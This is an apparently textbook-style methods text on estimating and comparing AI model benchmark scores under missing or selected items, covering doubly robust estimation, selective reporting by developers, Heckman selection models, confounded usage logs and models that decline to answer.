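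The code does not support the textbook's claim that the doubly robust estimator has the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE). To compute an RMSE, one should square the error in each repetition before averaging, so that the result reflects both bias and variance. The code averages the 500 estimates before squaring the difference from the truth, so its result measures only bias. An estimator that was 0.10 too high in half the repetitions and 0.10 too low in the rest would get an RMSE of zero.

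Including the variance changes the ranking of the estimators. For a system of ability 0, the standard deviation is about 0.045 for prediction, 0.07 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.10 for weighting. Prediction does best because the simulation gives it a Rasch model of the correct form, with only a random error in the ability, of standard deviation 0.3. Thirty answers chosen this way would give a larger error, about 0.43, but prediction would still do slightly better than the other two.

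The figure labelled bias is also misleading because it averages signed errors over all 50 systems, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The plain average is about 0.10 too low for a system of ability 1 and about 0.10 too high for one of ability −1.

The test also isn't really adaptive. The code draws all 30 items with probabilities based on the system's true ability, so no answer affects a later choice. The code also draws without replacement but uses the weights for draws with replacement, so the weights are only approximately right.

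The simulation shows that the plain average is badly biased when informative items are selected more often, and that using the known selection probabilities can remove nearly all of that bias. It does not test a score model of the wrong form, which is the case the doubly robust estimator is designed to handle. An exercise in the same chapter would test this, using answers generated from a richer model than the one used for prediction. However, the exercise always selects the most informative item, which leaves the weights undefined, so readers would need to randomise the selection rule first.

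### Predicting a benchmark score from a subset

Evidence from real benchmarks is less favourable to clever selection. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a system's full score from its answers to a few items. It used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 systems. The systems were split into sources, whose full results were known, and targets, which each method could test on only 50 items in the main experiments.

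In the familiar case, a random 75% of the systems were sources and the rest were targets. In the harder case, the weakest half were sources and the strongest 30% were targets, which resembles a developer using data from older systems to evaluate a new one. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Familiar, 50 items | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 200 | Stronger, 50 items | Stronger, 100 | Stronger, 200 |
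|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Item response model (P-IRT) | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Doubly robust | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The regression uses the source systems to estimate how scores on the 50 sampled items relate to the full score. It predicts the full scores of familiar systems very well, and choosing the 50 items more cleverly added little. For stronger systems that relation no longer holds, and the error hardly falls with more items because most of it is bias. In a comparison between a familiar system and a stronger new one, the error would be around 3 points for the familiar system and 14 for the new one, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

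The doubly robust method instead fits a regression for each target that predicts the target's score on an item from the older source systems' scores on that item. It uses these predictions as μ(X) in the doubly robust formula. Because the selection probability is known, the estimate remains consistent even though the predictions are less accurate for stronger systems. Some small-sample bias is still possible because the regression is fitted without cross-fitting, to the same 50 answers used to correct its predictions. With 50 items, this method beat the random-sample average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger systems.

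The gain was modest, though, averaging 30% for familiar systems and 13% for stronger ones with 50 items, and only 2% for stronger ones with 200. For a stronger system, testing 100 random items and taking the plain average gave a smaller error (3.1 points) than the doubly robust method with 50 (4.0). For familiar systems, 100 random items gave an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the regression with 50, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that a random sample twice as large beats every other method for these systems.

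### How many human reviews are needed

Known probabilities are equally useful when running the systems is cheap and grading their answers is expensive. In the two-stage design of *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, published in May 2026, an AI judge rates all N responses and people review a random n of them. The variance of the doubly robust average then determines how many reviews the evaluator needs. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision on their own, and R² the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. Solving the paper's variance equation for n gives

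n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

For a target equivalent to 200 human ratings, as in the earlier example, the formula gives these numbers of reviews:

| R² | 400 AI ratings | 1,000 AI ratings | 2,000 AI ratings | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 165 | 149 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 112 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 25 | 22 | 20 |

These numbers are for one system's average, and comparing two systems requires reviews for both. The reduction in reviews also depends on how well the AI judge's ratings predict people's. Guerdan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between GPT-5's ratings and people's, which corresponds to an R² of 0.18. At that R², an evaluator with 2,000 AI ratings would still need 167 human reviews to match the precision of 200 human reviews alone.

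The evaluator has to get R² from a pilot study, and a pilot value that is too high leads to too few reviews. If the pilot gives 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the planned 65 reviews give the precision of only 126 human ratings. The estimate remains unbiased, but its interval is wider than planned. The paper recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or checking a range of values.

The evaluator can also review some kinds of response more often than others. The paper's example has 500 responses on which the judge's R² is 0.8 and 500 on which it is 0.3, again with a target of 200. The design with the fewest reviews takes 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in all. Equal probabilities would take about 101. The difference is small because the best probabilities are proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance, so even when the judge is much more reliable on one kind,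 the best review rates differ only moderately. Across the paper's examples, the reduction in reviews reached 12.9% when R² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but was barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3. Poorly chosen probabilities can add far more reviews than the best ones save. Reviewing 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second would reach the same precision with 195 reviews, more than twice as many as the best design needs.

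An evaluator without a separate judge could allocate reviews by the tested system's own confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyses this design, in which people check a chosen share of the answers at each confidence level, with the shares either fixed in advance or learned from a pilot audit. Confidence only determines which of a system's answers people check. Weighting by the known probabilities recovers that system's average over all its answers, and the evaluator compares the averages for A and B. Adjusting the comparison itself for confidence could create a false gap, as in the earlier example.

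## Items chosen by developers and users

An evaluator who draws items at random knows how they were selected, but developers and users may choose items for reasons linked to the scores themselves, such as a system's failure on an item or a user's taste. When they do, selection is not ignorable, and adjusting for item features cannot remove the bias.

Suppose A's developer tests it on all 200 items in the running example and deletes half of the wrong answers before publishing, while B's developer publishes everything.

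| Items | Right | Wrong, published | Wrong, deleted | Published success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| Hard | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.571 | 0.400 |

A's published average is 130/165 = 0.788, 0.013 ahead of B's 0.775. Adjusting for difficulty lowers A's average to 0.759, but the true figure is 0.650. The adjusted gap is therefore −0.016 instead of −0.125. Knowing the exact selection probabilities (0.95 for easy items and 0.70 for hard ones) would not help, because weighting by them also gives 0.759. Weighting right answers by 1 and wrong answers by 2 would give the true 0.650, but an outsider cannot estimate these weights without the deleted scores.

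### Partly reported benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of 477 of these problems. OpenAI left out the other 23, whose solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.1, which came out the same month, scored 74.5%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.1 Improves Refactoring and Safety* (2025). Anthropic noted in its announcement that it scored its Claude 4 models on all 500 problems, so the two scores are for different sets of items.

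Leaving out problems was fairly common at the time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Claude Sonnet 3.7's score covered 489 problems, and Epoch's own runs use 484. There is little sign that OpenAI chose the 23 problems it left out by looking at GPT-5's results. It named all of them, gave a technical reason, and left out the same problems for the older models in its table.

Developers also leave out whole benchmarks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked what four vendors published about recent models. For seven benchmarks that test how well a model uses information in a long input, the vendors' main results tables contained none of the 28 possible results (one per vendor per benchmark), although four appeared in side experiments. For seven benchmarks of coding and agent work, the main tables contained 20 of 28 possible results.

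A table of benchmark results does not show why a result is missing. *GardenBench* (2026) raises the concern that providers can publish results only for benchmarks on which their models do well. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published results on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the best models score close to the maximum. Cost or marketing could also explain such an omission. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, citing contamination and tests that could reject correct solutions.

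*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for optimisation and strategic reporting by estimating models' capabilities from nine benchmarks that AI labs appeared to have optimised for, and again from ten others. The comparison gave no statistically significant evidence of either. With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and it cannot rule out selective reporting by any one developer.

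### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can bound a system's average on the whole list without making assumptions about the omitted items. If the system's published average is s on a share f of the items, its average on the whole list lies between fs, if every omitted answer is wrong, and fs + (1 − f), if every omitted answer is right.

| System | Published average | Problems used | All omitted wrong | All omitted right |
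|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 477 | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% |

OpenAI itself reported the lower figure for GPT-4.1 when it released that model. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4.1 regardless of the results on the omitted problems, but it may not score higher than Claude Opus 4.1, whose 74.5% lies inside GPT-5's range. These ranges don't include sampling error, which is about two percentage points for a success rate near 75% on 500 problems.

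The width of the range equals the share of items omitted, so a larger benchmark does not narrow it. Across the 14 long-context, coding and agent benchmarks above, the four vendors' main tables lack 36 of 56 results. If every benchmark were scored from 0 to 100, the range of possible values for a vendor's mean score over all 14 would be 64 points wide, on average across the four vendors.

Bounds cannot show which system is better when each item went to only one system. In the original 200-item example, A's average over all items could be anywhere from 0.440 to 0.840 and B's from 0.275 to 0.875, so the gap (A minus B) could be anywhere from −0.435 to +0.565. The lowest value assumes that A would have failed every item it was not given and B would have solved every item it was not given, and the highest assumes the reverse. With this layout, the range always has a width of 1 and always includes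 zero.

A modest assumption can narrow the range. In the example with deleted answers, A's true average must lie between 0.650 and 0.825, so the gap lies between −0.125 and +0.050. The analyst might assume that, at each level of difficulty, A did no better on the omitted items than on the published ones, which is reasonable if the developer wanted to look good. A's average is then at most 0.759, and the gap lies between −0.125 and −0.016. B is ahead throughout that range, although the analyst still does not know how many answers the developer deleted for being wrong.

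### Heckman's selection model

Bounds make no use of the pattern of omissions. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a model that does. It has one equation for whether a score appears and another for the score:

R = 1 if γ·W + u > 0, and R = 0 otherwise

Y = f(X) + ε

W contains the item features X and, ideally, an exclusion variable, which affects whether a score appears but not the score itself. The errors u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and ε has standard deviation σ. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded things that make a score more likely to appear also tend to make it higher. The expected value of a published score is then

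E[Y | W, R = 1] = f(X) + ρσλ(γ·W),

where λ is the standard normal density divided by the cumulative probability. The last term is the selection bias. It is largest for scores that were unlikely to appear: λ is 0.20 when the selection probability is 0.9, 0.80 when it is 0.5 and 1.16 when it is 0.3.

The two-step version of the method first fits a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which scores are published. It uses the fitted model to compute λ for each published score, then regresses those scores on the item features and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates f.

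An exclusion variable, such as a page limit, makes it possible to estimate selection bias. Suppose a developer grades similar items on a scale from 0 to 1 and describes them in two papers, one with plenty of space and one with a tight page limit. Each score has a 90% chance of appearing in the first paper and a 50% chance in the second. The published averages are 0.620 and 0.680. A page limit cannot change how well a system performs, so the difference of 0.060 must come from selection. Dividing it by the difference in λ, 0.603, gives ρσ = 0.10. The bias in the first paper is therefore 0.10 × 0.195 = 0.020, and the true expected score is 0.600.

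Without the page limits, items with the same features would all have the same selection probability, so the model could separate f(X) from the bias, which would also be a function of X, only by assuming that the errors are normal. Right-or-wrong scores cannot have normal errors, so for them the score equation also needs to be a probit or a similar model.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* measured how much the exclusion variable matters. It used neural networks for f and simulated 2,000 cases, about half with an observed outcome. For ρ = 0.9, the table shows how often nominal 90% intervals covered new outcomes in regions where at most 30% of cases were observed.

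| Method | With exclusion variable | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Joint fit of both equations | 89.1% | 84.7% |

When the exclusion variable was available, weighting by the true selection probabilities gave only 43.1% coverage, worse than using no weights. Weighting gives the most influence to cases that were unlikely to be observed, which have the largest selection bias.

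The 84.7% coverage for the joint fit without an exclusion variable is misleading, because the correction had not worked. The average prediction was still off by 0.582, more than the noise's standard deviation of 0.5. The intervals covered most outcomes because the networks' predictions differed from one another, which made the intervals wide.

The simulation also drew its errors from the normal distribution that Heckman's model assumes, which favours the method. In a test on real housing and wine data with artificial selection, the two-step correction had the best calibration in regions with few observations, apart from a model trained on the complete data, but no method reached its nominal coverage there.

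The same study fitted Heckman's model, without an exclusion variable, to results from Papers with Code, a former public collection of benchmark results. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of +1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other five estimates differed in sign. For two versions of the ImageNet image-recognition test, the correlation was 0.87, which would mean that authors tended to report better results than the recorded variables predicted. For machine translation, it was −0.90.

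The paper suggests page limits and the release dates of datasets as possible exclusion variables. Release dates look doubtful for language models, since older items may have leaked into training data and raised the scores directly. Page limits are more convincing for conference papers, but developers' web announcements have no page limit. Most results that AI companies publish today have no obvious exclusion variable, so bounds are safer than Heckman's correction.

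### Logs in which users choose the system

A usage log has a similar problem, because the user's unrecorded taste or skill can affect both the choice of system and the rating. Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining the log with a small randomised experiment and a replay of the models on stored prompts. The argument that this identifies each model's value has four steps:

1. Assign models to some users at random and collect their ratings. A user's taste is then unrelated to which model wrote the output.
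2. Use these ratings to estimate r(x, o), the average rating that users give to output o in response to prompt x.
3. Rerun each model on the stored prompts to see what it would have produced.
4. Average r(x, o) over each model's outputs.

The value of model a on prompt x is q(x, a) = E[r(x, O)], where O is an output that model a produces for x. Averaging q over prompts gives the model's overall value.

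Suppose half of a service's readers prefer concise summaries. They rate concise summaries 0.9 and detailed ones 0.5, while the other half rate every summary 0.6. System A writes concisely 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If the service assigned readers to systems at random, A would average 0.71 and B 0.59, a gap of 0.12. But readers who prefer concise summaries choose A 80% of the time, and the others choose it only 20% of the time. In the log, A averages 0.776 and B 0.596, so the gap appears to be 0.18.

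In the randomised ratings, concise summaries would average 0.75 and detailed ones 0.55. Applying these values to the replayed summaries gives the correct gap of 0.12. If the analyst replayed the summaries but took the values from the log, they would be 0.804 for concise summaries and 0.568 for detailed ones, because readers who like concise summaries see more of them. The estimated gap would then be too large, at 0.142.

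Randomisation alone gives an unbiased average for each model in the experiment. When ratings are scarce, replay helps by also using each rating of one model's output as evidence about similar outputs from the other models.

The argument depends on several assumptions besides randomisation. The replayed model must behave as it did in use, and its outputs must resemble ones that people rated in the experiment. Users must judge the same output the same way in both settings, and the experiment's prompts must be representative of the prompts of interest. The user's hidden traits must not affect the output once the prompt and the model are fixed. That assumption is plausible for a single answer but fails in a long conversation, where a skilled user steers the model with follow-up questions. The model must also affect the rating only through its output. This assumption would fail if users could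 see the model's name and rated a familiar brand more generously.

The log is not needed for identification, but it can reduce noise. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six families of estimators, which differ in what they use from the log. One test used 48 news articles and summaries from 20 models. A language model had rated the summaries, and the researchers resampled them to simulate logs and experiments, with users routed to models partly by their tastes. They measured regret, the average loss from following an estimator's recommendation instead of using the best model for each article. The table shows how far each family's regret exceeded that of the best family, averaged over 48 settings.

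| Family | Use of the log | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools log and experimental ratings, with a weight tuned on the experiment | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses log ratings alone | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Predicts ratings from the log, then corrects them with the experiment | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Ignores the log | 8.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | Predicts ratings from the log, then pools both sources to correct them | 24.0% |
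| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of prompts and outputs from the log, then fits experimental ratings to it | 77.6% |

A randomised rating was far more useful than a logged one. With one way of combining the quality ratings, 200 randomised ratings alone gave a regret of 0.0118 to 0.0121. The best method that used 20,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones reached 0.0120. OBS-Only also did well, although it has no protection against confounding, so the simulated tastes cannot have distorted recommendations much. Confounding in real logs could distort them more.

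The methods ranked differently at recommending a model for each article than at comparing the models' average values. With 20,000 logged ratings and between 100 and 800 randomised ones, Representation-EXP had the smallest error for average values, at 0.020. The error was 0.048 for CVCI and OBS-Only and 0.084 for EXP-Only. A doubly robust correction reduced the error of OBS-Only to 0.039 but increased the errors of the other three methods, nearly doubling that of EXP-Only. The correction multiplies each residual by the number of models in the experiment, so it adds a lot of noise when there are few ratings.

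A second test used software patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. When the reward depended on a patch's size and focus, Representation-EXP was among the best methods. Once the weight on whether the patch fixed the problem rose above about 0.25, methods that used the logged ratings directly outperformed it. The features it had learned from the log described a patch's style well but contained little information about whether the patch worked. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that no family of methods is best in every setting and advise running a live randomised test to confirm a decision to deploy a model.

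### Showing one of two responses at random

A service can randomise during ordinary use. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* describes a design that shows each user one of two models' responses at random. The user doesn't choose the model, so taste, skill and the unrecorded difficulty of the task are unrelated to which response appears. The service has to pay for a second response, but the user reads only one, which is easier than comparing two long answers. The results apply to users of that service who agree to rate responses, and they may not hold for anyone else.

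The paper also explains how to estimate selection probabilities that nobody logged. Its method is for algorithms that choose content partly at random, and it should also work for a router that chooses between A and B in this way. The analyst replays the router on a stored prompt until it has made its original choice r times. If that takes T replays, T/r is an unbiased estimate of one over the selection probability, which is the weight used in inverse-probability weighting. For example, if the router takes 20 replays to make its original choice 5 times, the estimated weight is 4.

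Replaying the router recovers its choice probabilities even if it relied on features that the analyst never measured, provided the replay gives it the same inputs. The provider must have kept the old version of the router. The analyst must still drop prompts that almost always go to the same model, because they lack overlap. Replay cannot recover the probabilities when the user chose the model, because the analyst cannot rerun the user's decision.

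### How strong an unrecorded reason must be

When no experiment is possible, a sensitivity analysis can show how much unrecorded selection it would take to change the conclusion. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* gives the bias that an unrecorded trait causes in a regression that adjusts for everything else. In the present setting, it is

bias = (effect of the trait on the score) × (difference in the trait between A's and B's items with the same features).

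The difference is an average that gives each kind of item the weight m(1 − m), as in the residual-on-residual estimator. For a binary trait, the difference is the gap between the share of A's items that have the trait and the share of B's items that do.

The residual-on-residual estimate in the running example is −0.140. If A is actually as good as B, A's items must have been harder in some way the difficulty label does not reflect. The table shows how unbalanced such a trait would have to be between A's items and B's.

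| How much the trait lowers the success rate | Extra share of A's items that must have it |
|---|---|
| 14 points | 100 points |
| 20 points | 70 points |
| 35 points | 40 points |
| 50 points | 28 points |

A trait that lowers the success rate by less than 14 percentage points could not erase B's lead, even if all of A's items had it and none of B's did. A trait that lowers it by 50 points, like the unrecorded difference between moderately hard and very hard items in the first section, would erase the lead if it were 28 points more common among A's items than among B's.

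Recorded features help indicate how much bias an unrecorded trait could plausibly cause. Ignoring difficulty would have shifted the estimate by 0.186, from −0.140 to +0.046. An unrecorded trait that caused three quarters as much bias in the opposite direction would be enough to cancel B's lead. Such a trait is unlikely if difficulty is by far the strongest influence on both assignment and scores, but quite possible if the analyst has recorded only one crude feature.

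Statistical significance is much easier to overturn. The estimate has a standard error of 0.065, so the upper end of its 95% interval is about −0.013. An imbalance of less than 3 points in a trait with a 50-point effect would move that end to zero.

The same approach works for omitted items. GPT-5 would match Claude Opus 4.1's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems if it solved about 66% of the 23 that OpenAI left out, which is 9 percentage points below its rate on the rest. A reader who thinks those 23 are unusually hard to solve would therefore put Claude Opus 4.1 ahead, but by far less than the sampling error.

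### Choosing among model variants

A developer can also gain an unfair advantage by testing many variants of a model on the full benchmark and publishing only the best score. That score is partly luck, and adjusting for item features cannot correct for this because every variant answered the same items.

The effect is smaller when the variants are more similar. Suppose 27 equally good variants each solve 75% of problems like those in a 500-item benchmark. The highest score would be about 3.9 points too high on average if their errors were independent, but about 1.2 points too high if their scores had a correlation of 0.9. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses 27 as a reference point because Meta reportedly tested that many Llama 4 variants privately before one release.

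Outsiders know neither the number of variants nor their correlation. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each assumed correlation, another form of sensitivity analysis. They examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 were not statistically significant even before any correction for hidden variants.

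Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard even when each developer submits only one model. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the tasks, ranking the models again and measuring how far each winner's score on the subset exceeds its original score. Correcting for it lowers the two tied leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

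Tuning prompts on benchmark items creates the same problem within a single model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by repeatedly splitting a separate set of items, using one part to choose among the tuned versions and the other to score them.

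## Items the model declines to answer

Developers and users choose which items a model is tested on, but the model can also affect which items are scored. It can reply that it does not know, refuse a request on safety grounds or, if it is an agent with a list of tasks, attempt only some of them. The items it skips have no score, and it would often have got them wrong.

Suppose both systems run on all 200 items in the running example, but only A may decline. B gets its usual 155 right.

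| Items | A answered | A right | A declined | Declined items A would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| Hard | 40 | 28 | 60 | 12 |
| All | 130 | 114 | 70 | 16 |

A's accuracy on the items it answered is 114/130 = 0.877, 0.102 above B's 0.775. If A had answered everything, it would have scored 0.650, 0.125 below B. Adjusting for difficulty only lowers A's average from 0.877 to 0.828, because among the hard items A mostly answered the ones it could solve, and the difficulty label doesn't show which those were.

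The effect can be large. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open language models on 500 factual questions. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, the models answered 7% to 9% of the questions on average. When told never to abstain, they got about 85% of those same questions right, compared with 47% of all 500.

### Forced accuracy and usefulness

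Forced accuracy is the average score a model would get if it had to answer every item. Usefulness is how well the model serves someone who sees its declines and can act on them, for example by asking a person instead. Declined items count as missing scores only when measuring forced accuracy. For usefulness, every item has a known outcome (right, wrong or declined), and the evaluator has to decide what each outcome is worth.

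The two can rank models differently. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option to decline. The table uses their counts for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which declined 56.6% of the questions, and Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined 27.2%.

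| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when forced to answer | 63.7% | 55.1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| Right minus wrong | 16.6 | 10.4 |
| Right minus four times wrong | −23.6 | −83.2 |

(The paper gives 60.5% for Gemma's accuracy on answered questions, which does not match its own counts of 41.6% right and 31.2% wrong.)

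Gemma gets more questions right than GPT-4o when both may decline, even though GPT-4o can answer more of them correctly. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would therefore put Gemma ahead. If a model loses k points for each wrong answer and none for declining, GPT-4o takes the lead once k exceeds about 0.65. With k = 4, both models score lower than one that declines every item.

Recent benchmarks penalize wrong answers by different amounts. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, in effect sets k = 1, so a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets k = 4 for products that answer questions from a collection of documents, so answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above k/(k + 1) = 0.8. The companies that make these products were not told about the scoring rule,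 so the test measures how readily the products decline in ordinary use.

A score can also improve because a model declines more. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including declines. A model that answers every question and gets any wrong has a rate of 100%. If GPT-4o withheld a random half of its forced answers, its rate would fall to about 27%, even though it would be no better at choosing which questions to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) raises this problem and recommends comparing models' error rates at the same share of questions answered.

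One measure of how well a model chooses what to decline does depend on forced accuracy. It adds the share of items the model answered correctly to the share it declined and would have got wrong. Assuming GPT-4o was equally accurate in both runs on the questions it chose to answer, it scores 52.9%. It would have scored 63.7% by never declining, because it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. The measure can also give a worse model a higher score. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) gives an example in which two classifiers decline the same kinds of input at the same rates. The one with lower forced accuracy (0.80 against 0.90) gets the higher score (0.72 against 0.66) because it would have got more of the declined inputs wrong.

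### The counterfactual score

Choe and colleagues' paper is the closest published precedent for adjusting a comparison for declined items. They call forced accuracy the counterfactual score. In one of their examples, a customer can query the free versions of two image-recognition services, which sometimes decline to answer, and wants to know which service's paid version is better. The paid versions never decline.

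Their paper writes R = 1 when the classifier abstains and π for the probability of abstaining. In the notation used here, R = 1 means that the system answered and π(X) is the probability that it answers. The target is the difference in counterfactual scores,

Δ = E[Y(A) − Y(B)],

where Y(A) and Y(B) are the scores the two systems would get on an item if neither could decline. Estimating Δ from the answered items requires ignorable selection and overlap for each system. Overlap here means that each system has some chance of answering every kind of input.

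In this setting, ignorable selection requires only that the test data be independent of the training data. A trained classifier's prediction depends only on the input, so its score depends only on the input and the true label. The classifier has no access to the label, so its decision to decline depends only on the input and perhaps a separate random draw. Among identical inputs, the decision is therefore unrelated to the score.

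The estimator is the doubly robust average from earlier, applied to each system separately. If φ_A and φ_B are the two systems' contributions on an item, the estimated gap Δ̂ is the average of φ_A − φ_B over all n items. The systems may have completely different rules for declining. The paper's theorem for differences says that, in large samples,

√n(Δ̂ − Δ) is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance Var(φ_A − φ_B).

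For each system, the theorem also requires the product of the errors in π̂ and μ̂ to shrink faster than 1/√n and the estimated contributions to approach the true ones. No other estimator has a smaller large-sample variance unless the analyst makes further assumptions about π and μ.

### How the estimator performed

Choe and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with 2,000 inputs in each of 1,000 runs. The inputs are random points in a square, a straight line divides the two classes, and 15% of the labels are flipped. Classifier A uses the correct line and B uses a curve. Each declines 80% of the points near its own boundary and 20% of the others.

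A's true accuracy is 0.86 and B's is 0.74. On the inputs they answer, A's accuracy is still 0.86 because its errors come only from the flipped labels, which are equally common everywhere. B's rises to 0.81 because its additional errors lie between its curve and the correct line, where it often declines. Comparing the classifiers only on answered inputs therefore shows less than half of the true gap.

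The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals missed the true gap, with the average width of the intervals in brackets.

| Learner | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
| Super learner (a mix of methods) | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

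With either flexible learner, the doubly robust intervals were valid and about half as wide as those from weighting alone. With linear learners, both nuisance functions were wrong, and the intervals were narrow enough to miss the true gap in every run. The probability of declining is high in a band around each boundary and low on both sides of it, and a linear model cannot represent that shape. An evaluator who fits a logistic regression to a few item features could make the same mistake and would not be able to detect it from a narrow interval.

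The validity of the doubly robust intervals also depended on overlap. In further simulations with the flexible learners, the intervals remained valid as long as the lowest probability of answering was at least 0.2. Below that, they missed the true gap too often.

The second test used 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers had the classifiers' hidden predictions, so they could check the results. They used the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities, in a form where higher is better.

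| Comparison | Gap with no declines | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, fixed confidence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.000 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same classifier, two random rules for declining | 0.000 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Different classifiers, same random rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the right answer, though the last one barely does. The first comparison succeeded partly by luck. With a fixed threshold, some images are always declined, so overlap fails. The estimate was still right because the stricter version declined every image that the other did, and their scores on declined images happened to be similar (0.604 and 0.576).

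These were image classifiers built on VGG-16, a network design from the mid-2010s. The test was also favourable because the nuisance models used the same 512 internal features from which the classifiers made their predictions, and so had all the information that determined whether a classifier declined. An outsider testing a commercial language model has no comparable information. As of December 2026, no published evaluation of language models appears to have used the counterfactual score.

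### Whether the conditions hold for language models

The argument for ignorable selection requires X to be the whole input. Evaluators usually have only a few features, such as topic and difficulty, while the language model receives the full prompt. Kumaran and colleagues measured how well various features predict when GPT-4o declines, using a pseudo-R², where 0 means no predictive value. The pseudo-R² was 0.019 for question difficulty, 0.017 for a summary of the question's text embedding, and 0.106 for GPT-4o's confidence in its forced answer. That confidence also closely tracked its error rate, so adjusting only for difficulty and embeddings would leave out something that influences both declining and accuracy.

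The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence signal directly by altering the model's internal activations. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest, which is good evidence that confidence drives the decision to decline.

An evaluator could add a model's confidence to X when estimating that model's own average over the full list. (The earlier warning was about comparing A with B at equal levels of confidence, which is a different calculation.) But measuring confidence in an answer normally requires the answer, and once the evaluator has the forced answer, no score is missing. Moon also asked the models, before they answered, whether they knew the answer. Their responses separated right from wrong forced answers with an AUC between 0.68 and 0.77, so adding this measure to X would remove part of the bias at best.

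Even adjusting for the whole prompt may not be enough. Choe and colleagues treat the prediction as fixed once the input is known, but a language model that samples its text can reason differently on each run. Suppose a model finds the right method and answers correctly on half of its runs of a problem, and declines on the rest. All its answers are right, but its accuracy if forced to answer every time could be little more than 0.5. The same random draws influence both the decision to decline and the score, so adjusting for features of the prompt cannot remove the dependence between them.

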